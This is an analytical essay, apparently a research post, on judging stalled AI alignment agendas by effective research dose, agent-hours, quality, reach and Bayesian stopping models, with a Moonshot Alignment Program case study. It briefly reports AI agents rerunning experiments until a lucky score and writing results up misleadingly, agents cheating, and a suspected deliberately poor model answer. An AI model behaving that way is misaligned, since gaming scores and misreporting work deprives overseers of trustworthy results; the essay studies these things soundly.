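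Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, then wrote up the results misleadingly. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, still failed to match it fully.

Kirgis and colleagues ran a more open-ended test (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers is a tiny sample, and R&D World notes that the graders knew the work was machine-generated. It also reports that the team could not fully test Fable 5 because Anthropic limits it on frontier AI research. If the same limits applied in Epoch AI's test, Fable 5's score there is a poor guide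 to what the model could do without them.

In alignment research, AI agents currently do a lot of work on problems with a trustworthy score and much less on problems where someone first has to work out what to measure. Wen and colleagues expect designing good evaluations to become the main bottleneck, and many agendas have already stalled at that step.

### 880,000 agent-hours

OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science (September 2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. An evaluator who simply added agents to a headcount would count them as about 10,000 people.

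10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 agent-hours

880,000 agent-hours ÷ 2,000 hours in a working year = 440 working years

If one agent-hour counts as one human hour, this project received 440 person-years of labour in under four days. That is about an eighth of the roughly 3,500 person-years that McAleese's figures imply for the history of technical AI safety. An alignment agenda that received agent labour at a similar rate for a week would appear to have had more effort than all but a few others ever have.

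The conversion leaves out several differences. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours can try many approaches, but no single line of thought can last longer than 88 hours, whereas a mathematician can return to a problem for ten years. The amount of work done in an agent-hour also depends on the hardware. If the same model runs on hardware that is twice as fast, the agents can do the same work in half as many agent-hours. The total may also omit some labour. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, the dose should also include the years that people spent on that work.

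### Discounting agent-hours

Converting agent-hours to human hours requires tasks that both agents and humans have attempted. The August study gives a crude estimate of about one human hour per agent-hour on its task. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass the best human idea, or 32 agent-hours if all five worked throughout. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours each across seven failures, or up to 32 human hours per failure.

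A rate of one is probably too high, even for that task, because the researchers could not revise their ideas and some may have worked for less than their eight hours. In Epoch AI's test, the rate was effectively zero, since neither model matched the human method within its budget. In both tasks, the goal was to find a better way to train a model and improve a score. But the agents in August were competing with untested ideas from a day's work, while the models in Epoch AI's test had to match a finished piece of research.

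The rate also changes as models improve. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by METR, which evaluates AI systems, researchers used either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to speed up a training script. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is a single task, but it means that even a person-year is no longer a stable unit, since the same researcher may do considerably more research in a year in 2026 than in 2022.

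Agents also duplicate one another's work. Chen and colleagues found that 98 percent of the methods for sycophancy relied on the same basic technique, and 95 percent of those for power seeking were variants of another. When Wen and colleagues did not give their agents different starting points, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made less progress. This is a serious problem for measuring the dose of a particular agenda, because agents told only to raise a score may converge on a popular method and never try the agenda's own idea.

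A simple formula can combine these discounts:

discounted hours = agent-hours × exchange rate × share of the work that is distinct

It has to be applied separately to each kind of work. In the invented agenda about detecting deception, for example, agents might put in 20,000 hours, nominally ten working years. The exchange rates and shares below are also invented.

| Kind of work | Agent-hours | Exchange rate | Distinct share | Discounted hours |
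|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning detectors to raise a score | 16,000 | 1 | 0.25 | 4,000 |
| Working out why detectors fail on other models | 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Total | 20,000 | | | 4,100 |

The ten years convert to about two, nearly all of them spent on tuning. Even at an exchange rate ten times as high, the harder question would have received only half a working year. Using a single rate for all 20,000 hours would have hidden how little work went into that question.

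The time that people spend directing and checking agents can be considerable, and it should count as ordinary human labour. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check all of an AI system's research carefully, although Chen and colleagues caught cheating in only 2.4 percent of their agents' attempts, and most of it was rerunning a method in the hope of a lucky score.

Nobody knows the exchange rates for alignment, and they may differ a lot between fields. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares historical records and finds a clear acceleration in mathematics and in the discovery of software vulnerabilities. It finds none in seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, although two of those records include contributions from language models. If alignment follows the same pattern, agents may help mathematical agendas more than those that depend on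 slow improvements to training methods.

Until better conversion rates exist, an evaluator should report the raw quantities next to any converted figure: the model used, the number of agents, their running time, the cost, the GPU-hours, and the amount of human supervision. Anyone with a better rate can then recalculate the figure.

### Stalls from before such labour existed

An agenda that stalled in 2021 had none of this AI labour, so its record may be weak evidence of what the idea could achieve now. Whether the idea deserves another test depends on why the agenda stalled.

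The best candidates for retesting are agendas that had too few people to run all their experiments or work on all their conjectures, and whose results others could check. Weak-to-strong supervision fits this description, and the April study retested it for about the cost of a few weeks of a researcher's time. The retest greatly changed the result on small models but left the result on a production model uncertain.

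Extra labour would less clearly help when researchers have found a specific obstacle, such as obfuscated arguments in debate. AI agents might help devise a fix, but they still have a poor record of producing new ideas. They cannot yet help an agenda that stalled because nobody could say what would count as success.

An evaluator who records a stall should therefore note its date and the best models available to the researchers at the time. If agents have since worked through an agenda's open experiments and it is still stuck, the stall is stronger evidence against the agenda than it was in 2021. If nobody has had agents try the experiments, defenders who blame a shortage of researchers need to explain why they haven't spent $18,000 to run them.

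## Measuring quality and reach

A useful rating of research quality must allow a failed agenda to score high and a successful one to score low. People usually judge research by its results, but this doesn't help them tell whether a stalled agenda was carried out well. If good work means work that succeeded, every failed agenda was badly done by definition, and no failure can count as evidence against an idea.

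Carroll and colleagues mention that quality of delivery can be judged against the programme's own techniques or an outside ideal, and neither benchmark depends on whether the participants got better. For research, the outside benchmark is the better choice, because judging work by the agenda's own prescriptions would mostly measure adherence again.

*Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* (Bergvall, Linde and colleagues, 2024) uses a scheme from Donabedian that separates structure (the qualifications of staff), process (what staff do) and outcome (whether patients improve). An evaluator of a research agenda can keep results out of the rating by scoring only structure and process. The evaluator can check a proposed measure by asking whether someone could fill it in before learning if the idea worked. Citations and prizes fail this check because they go mostly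 to work that succeeded.

### Six measures of quality

These six measures pass the check. The list is a proposal, and nobody has tested it on research agendas.

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant training | Courses and earlier work in the methods the agenda needs | Credentials are a poor guide to skill |
| Years on the problem | Each person's time on this agenda or a close relative | Long service can mean attachment to one approach |
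| Supervision | Hours spent with an experienced researcher | A named mentor may hardly ever meet the team |
| Access to models | Which models, from what date, and whether researchers could see inside them | Access may come too late, and some theory needs none |
| External review | Outsiders' judgement of the methods | Reviewers who know the result tend to judge the methods by it |
| Replication | Whether another group got the same result, positive or negative | A badly designed experiment can replicate perfectly |

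Training is the easiest of these to look up and probably the most overrated. Bergvall and colleagues studied 29 Swedish therapists who all had the equivalent of about a year of full-time training in cognitive behavioural therapy. In a role-play with a standardised patient, 24 percent scored below the threshold for competence. *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes*, a study of therapy for anxious young people, reports a correlation of 0.38 between formal training and adherence. The correlation between training and competence was only 0.20 after the researchers removed the part of competence that adherence could explain. Training may therefore be a better indicator of whether people use a method than of how well they use it. In alignment, it is also unclear what training is relevant, since a doctorate in machine learning is little preparation for agent foundations.

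The evidence on whether experience improves fidelity is mixed. Berkel and colleagues cite one study in which experienced teachers followed a programme more closely and another in which they dropped the parts they thought ineffective. Similarly, a researcher who has worked on an agenda for ten years may know which experiments are pointless, or may have stopped running the ones that could prove the idea wrong.

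Researchers should not rate their own work. In one case mentioned by Berkel and colleagues, programme staff's ratings of their own delivery correlated negatively with observers' ratings. Hindsight can bias outside reviewers, but an evaluator can reduce this bias by giving them the plan and methods without the results. This is feasible for experiments but hardly feasible for proofs, where the argument is the result.

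The Swedish role-play suggests a more direct test. Every therapist faced the same patient, so nobody's score depended on having an easy or difficult caseload. An evaluator could give research teams a problem with a known answer, such as a model trained to deceive in certain situations. If a team can't find deception that an evaluator planted, its failure to find any elsewhere is weak evidence that none exists. Conceptual work has no obvious equivalent of this test.

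### Does quality matter apart from adherence?

Rating quality separately is worthwhile only if quality affects outcomes in ways that adherence ratings don't capture. Some evidence from programmes for children and families suggests that it does, but this evidence is weaker than it first appears.

*Quality Matters* (Humphrey, Barlow and Lendrum, 2017) studied PATHS, a curriculum that teaches children to understand emotions and manage their behaviour, in 69 classrooms in England with 1,721 pupils. Observers watched one lesson per teacher and rated it on ten scales. The ratings fell into two groups, one for following the lesson plan and one that combined teaching quality with pupils' engagement. The correlation between the two groups was 0.02, but this exaggerates their independence because the study used Varimax rotation, a statistical method that normally keeps such groups uncorrelated.

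In a survey some months after the observed lessons, pupils in classes rated high on quality and engagement scored 0.26 standard deviations lower on behaviour problems than pupils in low-rated classes. Adherence to the lesson plan did not predict any of the five outcomes. The quality result is fragile because it appeared for only one outcome, and its reported p-value of 0.04 matches a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.08 from the same figures.

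More lessons were associated with worse social skills. Humphrey and colleagues speculate that some teachers rushed, or that teachers with difficult classes gave more lessons. The second explanation has a parallel in research, where an agenda may receive extra staff because it is in trouble.

Hur, Chilenski and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Program Implementation Quality in Family-Focused Substance-Use Prevention*, followed 673 young people whose families had attended a prevention programme. Adherence did not predict later substance use, but it ranged only from 84 to 97 percent, which left little variation to test. Across the whole sample, quality and engagement were at most marginally linked to later use. Among the quarter of participants at high initial risk, engagement seemed to matter a lot. Each additional standard deviation of engagement narrowed the gap between them and the others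 by 0.80 standard deviations on an index of alcohol, cigarette and marijuana use, and by 1.06 on an index of illicit drug use. At average engagement the gaps were only 0.74 and 0.79, so one more standard deviation of engagement would have more than closed both, which is hard to believe.

Psychotherapy research gives less support. Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis*, pooled studies of therapy for children and adolescents. Adherence had a correlation of 0.096 with outcomes, accounting for just under 1 percent of the variation. The correlation for competence, based on nine effect sizes, was 0.026 and not significantly different from zero. Neither adherence nor competence predicted improvement among the Swedish patients. However, Bergvall and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of cognitive behavioural therapy that found a correlation of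 0.38 between competence and outcomes for depression.

These results justify rating quality separately, because a team can evidently follow a plan closely and still carry it out badly. They are far too inconsistent to use for setting weights. They are also not good evidence that adherence is unimportant in research, because most of the therapists and teachers in these studies followed their manuals fairly well, whereas most of the work under an agenda's name may have little to do with its idea. Berkel and colleagues expect good delivery to achieve little if staff leave out the core components. Excellent experiments on some other question would likewise be useless for testing an agenda's idea.

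### Two counts of reach

Berkel and colleagues define a programme's reach as how well its participants represent the people it is meant for, so high attendance alone is not enough. Similarly, a research agenda can attract many groups that all work on its easiest part. Measuring its reach therefore requires both the number of independent groups and the share of the agenda's stated sub-problems that anyone has attempted.

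Two groups are independent if a mistake by one would not automatically become a mistake by the other. Groups that share a supervisor, a dataset or most of their code should usually count as one. A sub-problem counts as attempted if someone has reported a result on it, including a failure, but not if it has only been mentioned under "future work". The list of sub-problems should be one the founders wrote early on, because anyone can later raise the share attempted by splitting an easy sub-problem into three.

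Suppose that the invented agenda about detecting deception has spread to four groups, A to D, and that its founders listed five sub-problems.

| Sub-problem | Groups that attempted it |
|---|---|
| Obtain small models whose deceptive answers are known | A, B, C, D |
| Train detectors on the internal activity of those models | A, B, C, D |
| Test the detectors on larger models | A, D |
| Check that the detectors respond to deception and not to the topic of the question | B |
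| Check that the detectors still work on models trained to evade them | None |

Group D's leader was a student of group A's leader, and D uses A's code and examples of deception, so the two count as one and the agenda has three independent groups. Together they have attempted four of the five sub-problems. Only A and D have tested the agenda's claim that detectors carry over to larger models, and if A mislabelled its examples, no group's results would reveal it. The two counts don't show this weakness, so an evaluator should publish the whole table with them.

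### Ten people in one organisation or in four

Ten people in one organisation generally test an idea less well than ten people in four, because colleagues share tools, assumptions and a manager. Suppose any team has a 30 percent chance of making a mistake that hides a real success. With all ten people on one team, there is a 30 percent chance that a good idea will look dead. With four independent groups, all four would have to make such a mistake:

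0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or about 0.8 percent

Groups of two or three people may well make more mistakes than a team of ten. But even if each of four independent groups had a 50 percent chance of missing the success, all four would miss it only about 6 percent of the time. Real groups are never fully independent, since they read the same papers and use the same benchmarks, so the advantage is smaller.

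Spreading people across several groups has drawbacks. If each group has a 5 percent chance of reporting a false success, the chance of at least one among four groups is 19 percent. This is one reason to record replication as well. Some experiments also need a large team, or an unreleased model that only one company's staff can use.

### The Moonshot Alignment Program

The 2025 Moonshot Alignment Program had a very ambitious aim but produced very little research, and its records are good enough to score. AI Plans, which also runs alignment hackathons, planned it as a five-week sprint starting on 2 August. The announcement, *Directly try solving alignment for 5 weeks*, asked participants to work on "the hard part of alignment", meaning methods for getting an AI to do what people want that would still work for superintelligence. It offered five tracks: the theory of agents, building and testing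 such agents, designs inspired by the brain, better training on human preferences, and an open track for anything else. Participants would work in teams of three to five for at least ten hours a week.

According to the Moonshot Alignment Program's *How is the program structured*, teams would spend a week reviewing earlier attempts, two weeks running experiments and a week trying to break their own method. In the last week, they would write up the method in a falsifiable form.

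*Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* is the organiser's account of a programme that drew 298 applicants, about half of them with PhDs. The organiser had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, then found that nobody else on the team could write it. A teammate's custom reviewing software took several days to fix and was slower than working by hand. The research guides for the tracks were also much harder to write than expected. The programme began two weeks late with the guides unfinished, and about 15 people took part.

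| Measure | Plan | What the organiser's accounts show | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant training | A test of 15 multiple-choice questions | Many applicants had PhDs, but there are no figures for participants | Unknown |
| Years on the problem | Research experience preferred, not required | No figures | Unknown |
| Supervision | Guides, and mentors when available | Guides late, mentors poorly coordinated | Low |
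| Access to models | Credits for TPUs, Google's AI chips | No mention of their use | Unknown |
| External review | Comments on proposals, and senior researchers judging posters | No mention of either taking place | Unknown |
| Replication | None | None | Low |
| Independent groups | Teams of three to five | Five full teams at most, all relying on one organiser and one set of guides | Low |
| Sub-problems attempted | Broad tracks | No list to count against | Unknown |

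The supervision rating shows how a head count can mislead. *Announcing the Moonshot Alignment Program* names four mentors, about one for every four participants, though the other announcement lists two of them as research assistants. MATS (2025), a research training programme that ran the same summer, had 57 mentors for 98 scholars. By that ratio, MATS scholars had about twice as much supervision, but the real difference was probably much larger. MATS lasted ten weeks and provided stipends, office space and computing resources, with an extension of 6 to 12 months for some scholars, according to *Apply to MATS 8.0* (2025). The Moonshot organiser later mentioned that people had not joined the mentors' research, and resolved to give mentors clear schedules so as not to waste their time again.

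The dose was also tiny. Fifteen people working ten hours a week for five weeks put in 750 hours, less than 0.4 person-years. Split evenly across the five tracks, that is 150 hours each, or under four weeks of full-time work for one person. If the late start shortened the programme to three weeks, each track got 90 hours.

The outcome is therefore almost no evidence for or against agent foundations, brain-inspired designs or the other ideas the programme was meant to pursue. With so little work done, the programme would have ended without a solution to alignment whether the ideas were good or bad, so counting the result against them would be a Type III error. The organiser blames mostly fixable mistakes in running the programme. That explanation is convenient because it doesn't fault the ideas, but the figures for people and hours support the same conclusion on their own.

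Even the more technical members of the programme's team had to do a great deal of preliminary reading and mathematics to write the guides. Participants had about 50 hours each and could easily have spent most of that time catching up.

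## How far a stall should lower confidence in the idea

The Moonshot programme is an easy case, because 750 hours of work could hardly have solved alignment however good the ideas were. Most stalled agendas have had much more work than that, but not enough to count as a full trial. In those cases, a funder needs to know how much a given amount of fruitless work should lower confidence in the idea.

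Economists have a simple probability model for this kind of question. It uses three numbers: how likely the idea seemed at the start, how much work has gone into it, and how much work a sound idea would typically need. The first is a judgement, the second can be estimated by an evaluator, and the third is by far the hardest to get.

### The model in plain steps

Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, study people who choose between a safe project with a known payoff and a risky one that is either good or bad. A bad project never pays, and a good one pays nothing until a breakthrough at a random time, so at first nobody can tell them apart. Their examples include academics who share a research agenda. Nobody seems to have used the model to judge stalled alignment agendas, and combining it with effective dose is untested.

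Call an idea sound if enough work on it would eventually produce a result that the agenda's own plan counts as major progress. The model then needs three symbols:

- p is the probability, before any work, that the idea is sound.
- D is the effective dose in person-years.
- 1/λ is the average effort a sound idea needs before its first major result. If the average is 100 person-years, λ is 0.01, and each person-year has about a 1 percent chance of success.

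The chance that a sound idea has still produced nothing after D person-years is exp(−λD). If sound ideas need 100 person-years on average to produce a result, this chance is 0.37 after 100 person-years, so more than a third of them would look like failures at that point.

Suppose there are 1,000 agendas, 300 of them sound, and each receives 100 person-years. About 110 of the sound ones still have no major result, and neither do any of the 700 unsound ones. Of the 810 stalled agendas, 110 are sound, or 14 percent. In general:

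confidence after a stall = p × exp(−λD) / (p × exp(−λD) + 1 − p)

With p at 0.30 and an average of 100 person-years, confidence falls to 0.28 after 9 person-years, 0.14 after 100 and 0.02 after 300. If three people work for three years without a major result, that is 9 person-years and should lower confidence by only about two percentage points, though it may feel conclusive to them. The Moonshot programme's 0.4 person-years would lower confidence from 0.300 to 0.299 even if all of them had gone to one idea. In this model, a Type III error is treating exp(−λD) as close to zero when it is close to one.

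Cripps and colleagues derive the decline from Bayes' rule. Each further person-year without a breakthrough should lower confidence only slightly, by about λ × p × (1 − p), which is 0.2 percentage points at the start of this example.

People who disagree about p can still agree on how strongly a stall counts against the idea. After 100 person-years without a result, someone who began at 0.60 should be at 0.36, and someone who began at 0.10 should be at 0.04. In both cases, the odds (the probability that the idea is sound divided by the probability that it isn't) fall to 37 percent of their starting value.

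### Only effective dose counts

An agenda that received 50 person-years at 40 percent adherence has an effective dose (D) of 20 person-years, so confidence falls from 0.30 to 0.26. Counting all 50 regardless of adherence would lower it to 0.21. D also includes AI labour, discounted for duplication and for tasks that agents do badly.

Errors in measuring a small dose change confidence only a little. The coders who could only place an agenda's effective dose between 12 and 24 person-years would put confidence between 0.25 and 0.28. For natural abstractions, the sevenfold range of 3 to 22 person-years gives 0.26 to 0.29, if p and the average are the same as in the example. Errors in measuring adherence matter more at larger doses. If an agenda has received 300 person-years and coders can't agree whether adherence was 30 or 60 percent, confidence could be 0.15 at the lower figure or 0.07 at the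 higher.

### If the difficulty is unknown

In research, nobody knows how hard the problem is for a sound idea, although the model so far has treated this as known. One way to represent the uncertainty is to give λ an exponential distribution with mean 1/100. The chance that a sound idea has produced nothing then becomes 1 / (1 + D/100), which shrinks much more slowly than exp(−λD) does with λ fixed.

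A long stall now has two possible explanations, because the idea may be unsound, or it may be sound and harder than expected. The second takes some of the blame off the idea. After 300 person-years, confidence is 0.10 instead of 0.02. (This distribution includes some sound ideas that are so hard that the average effort is infinite. The figure of 100 person-years becomes the median.)

Another assumption was that success could come at any moment, but many agendas require several steps to succeed in sequence. Suppose there are three stages, each needing about 33 person-years on average, so the total is still 100.

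| Effective dose (person-years) | Known difficulty | Uncertain difficulty | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.299 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.295 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 300 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.003 |

With three stages, 9 person-years without a final result are almost no evidence against the idea, since even a sound idea would have a 99.7 percent chance of being unfinished. By 300 person-years, the stall lowers confidence more than in the simple model, because a sound idea would have had time to finish despite ordinary bad luck at every stage. That steep fall in confidence depends on knowing how hard the stages are. If their difficulty is uncertain in the same way as before, confidence is 0.298 after 9 person-years and 0.10 after 300. This last version is probably the most realistic for an ambitious agenda.

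The versions barely differ in the first two rows of the table, where many small theoretical agendas belong. In every version, a stall after 20 person-years should lower confidence only slightly if a sound idea needs about 100.

### Why milestones carry information

A funder who watches only for the final result of a three-stage agenda learns very little for decades of person-years, and would learn much more by watching for the first stage. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* (Wolf, 2018) analyses a two-stage project of unknown quality. A good project tends to pass the first stage sooner than a bad one, and only a good project can pass the second. The effort it took to pass the first stage is therefore evidence, though not proof, of the whole project's quality.

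Suppose a sound idea needs an average of 33 person-years to reach its first milestone, and an unsound one needs 100. Confidence again starts at 0.30.

| What the funder knows | Confidence |
|---|---|
| No final result after 9 person-years | 0.299 |
| Milestone reached at 9 person-years | 0.52 |
| Milestone not yet reached after 9 person-years | 0.26 |
| Milestone reached at 100 person-years | 0.15 |
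| Milestone not yet reached after 100 person-years | 0.05 |

In this example, reaching the milestone after about 55 person-years leaves confidence in the idea unchanged. Reaching it after 100 lowers confidence, even though the agenda has succeeded at something. An evaluator who records only which milestones an agenda has passed, and not how much work each one took, would miss this.

A stall should lower confidence in an idea only if sound ideas reach the missed milestone sooner than unsound ones. Wolf contrasts the model with earlier work by Moroni, in which the first stage carries no information about the second. For amplification, RLHF was close to being an uninformative first stage of this kind. Debate had a better early test, which was whether an honest debater can beat a dishonest one. The discovery of obfuscated arguments counted against debate long before anyone had a finished system.

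Wolf also concludes that a funder should give a team that succeeds early a longer deadline for the second stage. If the first success comes late, the funder may do better to continue the project with a different team. A team may also have an incentive to work less than it claims, because the delay makes the funder too pessimistic about the project, and the funder may then offer a larger reward for the next stage to keep the team motivated. With good records of delivered dose, the funder could see that the delay came from a lack of work. In Wolf's simulations, splitting a project into stages tends to be worthwhile when the initial chance of success is low, as it is for many alignment agendas.

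### Recent work and hidden mistakes

Work done last month has rarely had time to produce a result. In a working paper, Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) add a fixed delay between investment and outcome to a similar model, so that today's successes depend on earlier effort. For a stalled agenda, D should then exclude work too recent to have produced results. Suppose an agenda has received 100 person-years, 60 of them in the past two years, and results take two years to appear. Only 40 person-years count as evidence, and confidence is 0.22 instead of the 0.14 it would be if all 100 counted. The delay matters in alignment because so much of the field's work is recent.

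The model also assumes that each additional person-year is a fresh chance of success, which is wrong if a team has made a mistake that would hide any success. With the earlier figure of a 30 percent chance of such a mistake, confidence is 0.13 instead of 0.02 after one team has put in 300 person-years without a result, and more work by that team could not bring it below 0.11. If four independent teams each put in 75 person-years without a result, confidence is 0.06. Quality and reach therefore affect how much evidence the same dose provides.

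### Where an estimate of needed effort can come from

All the figures so far depend on an average of 100 person-years, which is only an illustration. Changing it has a much larger effect than the uncertainty about dose. For natural abstractions, with the low and high estimates of effective dose:

| Average effort a sound idea needs | Confidence after 3 person-years | Confidence after 22 person-years |
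|---|---|---|
| 10 person-years | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 100 person-years | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 person-years | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The choice of average largely determines the conclusion, so it would be better to take the average from an outside record than from the agenda's founders or critics. A few people have tried to find such a record.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the work done on alignment with the work that went into other large problems.

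| Problem | Person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | About 200 years, to 1900 |
| Rocketry to the end of the Apollo programme | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
| P versus NP, unsolved | 3,000–6,000 so far | 55 years |
| AI alignment and safety, unfinished | 3,600–27,000 so far | 25 years |

(P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.)

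The essay's author then compares alignment with the finished projects at the point when they had received as much work as alignment has now. Steam safety reached 3,600 person-years around 1870, when engineers had safety valves and the beginnings of boiler inspection but most of the laborious work was still ahead. At 27,000 person-years, it was nearly or completely finished. Rocketry reached the same amounts between 1945 and 1954, when the best rockets could fly about 200 miles. The author thinks alignment is less advanced than steam safety was after similar amounts of work and more advanced than rocketry was, so its difficulty probably lies between the two. The author guesses that alignment is 10 to 20 percent done, but calls this a gut feeling.

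Language models produced the effort estimates, and some of them fail a simple check. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated the steam figures. Boiler inspectors account for about two thirds of the total, at 10,000 to 20,000 person-years. But the note beside that entry lists 500 to 1,500 inspectors for 45 years, which comes to 22,500 to 67,500 person-years.

To estimate the person-years of work on alignment, the author asked several models and kept the lowest and highest answers. Using McAleese's data and some web research, Claude gave estimates of 4,500–12,000 and 5,300–8,700, while ChatGPT gave 9,000–23,000 and 12,000–26,000. The author found no clear reason for the gap, apart from how much each model adjusted McAleese's numbers, and wondered whether one model was deliberately doing the task badly. Claude also estimated 5,000–7,500 person-years under McAleese's own narrower definition, but adding up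 McAleese's fitted curve gives about 3,500.

In the comments on *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, one reader objected that a person-year of research achieves much more today than in the 1800s. The author agreed, but replied that the 10 percent estimate rests mostly on progress in the last five years and so already allows for modern productivity. That is a fair defence of the estimate, but not of the comparison with steam engines, which treats a person-year in each field as equal.

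These totals are also hard to apply to a single agenda, because they include much routine engineering and inspection and measure the effort to finish a whole field's work. Without the inspectors, the steam figure drops to roughly 2,600 to 9,500 person-years. If alignment has had 10,000 person-years and is 10 to 20 percent done, it needs 50,000 to 100,000 in total, or about 700 to 1,400 for each of Arb Research's 70 or so agendas. But an agenda's first major result should take much less work than its full share of a solution, and many agendas may not be needed. The comparison gives some reason to think that an average of 100 person-years is not absurdly high, but it supports little beyond that.

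### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

For theoretical agendas, mathematical conjectures seem like a closer comparison. They have clear success conditions, and the dates they were posed and settled are usually on record.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, of which mathematicians had resolved 60 by January 2012. A constant 1 percent chance of resolution per year, which implies an average wait of 100 years, fitted the data reasonably well. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a page from the research group AI Impacts, used a similar list with updates to 2020 and found a half-life of 117 years. That implies an average wait of about 169 years, compared with 100 in the earlier paper.

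The simple model assumes a constant yearly chance, so the fit is mildly encouraging. But Hisano and Sornette could not distinguish the fitted distribution from three others, and they judged the data too sparse and too distorted for firm conclusions. The number of mathematicians grew over the period, which makes it hard to tell how productive each one was. The list probably also omits many conjectures that were solved within a few years, since problems tend to become famous by resisting attempts to solve them. Bergal adds that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would bias the figures the other way.

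Alignment agendas presumably go through a similar selection. An idea that succeeds early becomes part of ordinary practice, while one that remains unresolved for ten years gets a name and an entry in surveys.

Neither study measures effort. A conjecture that stayed open for a century may have had five person-years of serious work or five thousand, so the waiting times can't give a value for 1/λ. They are also becoming a poor guide to future waits. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that on August 1 OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by an unreleased model, Astra, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. If AI labour shortens the wait for a proof, the old averages will be too high.

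The most useful record would cover abandoned projects as well as successful ones, but alignment research has no such record. Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino had one for projects submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains internet standards. In *Learning When to Quit*, they used it to estimate a model in which researchers improve their ideas, learn whether others will adopt them, and give up as they become pessimistic.

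Until someone collects such data, an evaluator should calculate confidence for several values of 1/λ, perhaps 30, 100 and 1,000 person-years. If the decision is the same for all of them, the uncertainty doesn't matter. Otherwise, reporting a single figure would be misleading.

### Programme effects and the 60 percent level

Prevention researchers have much better evidence on how poor delivery weakens results. In *Implementation Matters*, Durlak and DuPre (2008) reviewed five meta-analyses covering 483 studies, and 59 further studies, mostly of programmes for children and adolescents. Average effects were two to three times as large in the better-implemented programmes. For example, mentoring programmes that monitored implementation had an average effect of 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.06 for those that reported no monitoring. But monitoring is only a rough sign of good delivery,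 and organisations that monitor their programmes may also be better run in other ways.

Their most dramatic example is an analysis by Derzon and colleagues of 46 drug-prevention programmes. The average effect was 0.02, close to zero, and at 21 sites the comparison group did better than the participants. Derzon and colleagues then used regression to project the effect if staff had delivered the programmes consistently and intensively and the comparison groups had received no other services. The projected effect was 0.24, twelve times as large. It would be a mistake to expect a gain that large from better implementation, because nobody ran those ideal programmes and one of the adjustments concerns the comparison groups, not delivery.

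Most of the 59 further studies also linked better implementation to better results. In eight of the 14 that did not, implementation varied so little that a link would have been hard to detect. *Implementation of social and emotional learning interventions in applied settings* (Barnes, Domitrovich and Jones, 2023) cites a later meta-analysis of 213 school programmes with the same general result.

Durlak and DuPre found positive results at around 60 percent implementation. Few studies reached more than 80 percent, and none recorded 100 percent for every provider. The 60 percent figure doesn't establish that an agenda has had a fair test once it has received that share of its planned dose.

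Even for programmes, 60 percent is not a tested threshold, and Durlak and DuPre warn that labels such as "high" and "low" implementation are meaningful only within a single study. Measures still differ widely between studies. *Opportunities to Improve the Implementation of Relational Health Interventions for Children* reviews trials of programmes for families and finds that all the studies that assessed implementation developed their own measures. A programme that scores 60 percent on one study's measure might therefore score 40 or 80 percent on another's.

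In research, the planned dose may also be far too small. If the founders asked for a tenth of what a fair trial of the idea needs, delivering 60 percent of their plan would provide 6 percent of the necessary dose.

The results also accumulate differently. A pupil who attends 12 of 20 lessons may get a good part of the benefit, and an evaluator can average over hundreds of pupils. An agenda that has done 60 percent of the work towards a proof may have no proof. The evidence from programmes supports the model's assumption that a sound idea can fail for lack of implementation, but it can't show how much work an alignment agenda should need to succeed if its idea is sound.

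### When lower confidence is a reason to stop

A fall in confidence does not by itself tell a funder to stop. Cripps and colleagues calculate a cut-off below which a single decision-maker should abandon the risky project:

cut-off = μs / ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs)

Here, s is the yearly value of the safe alternative, g is the yearly value of a sound risky project, and μ is the yearly discount rate divided by a sound project's yearly chance of a breakthrough.

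Suppose a sound agenda would be worth five times as much as the alternative. A funder who considered only the coming year's expected payoff would stop when confidence fell below 0.20. Starting from 0.30, with an average of 100 person-years, that happens after about 54 person-years. But continuing might also show that the idea works. With ten people on the agenda and a discount rate of 5 percent, the formula gives a cut-off of about 0.08, reached after about 164 person-years.

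A deadline makes it sensible to stop sooner. If there is also a 15 percent chance each year that events make both projects worthless, the total discount rate is about 20 percent and the cut-off rises to 0.14. The agenda would reach it after about 94 person-years. Two funders who agree on every fact about a stalled agenda may therefore decide differently if one expects powerful AI systems much sooner than the other.

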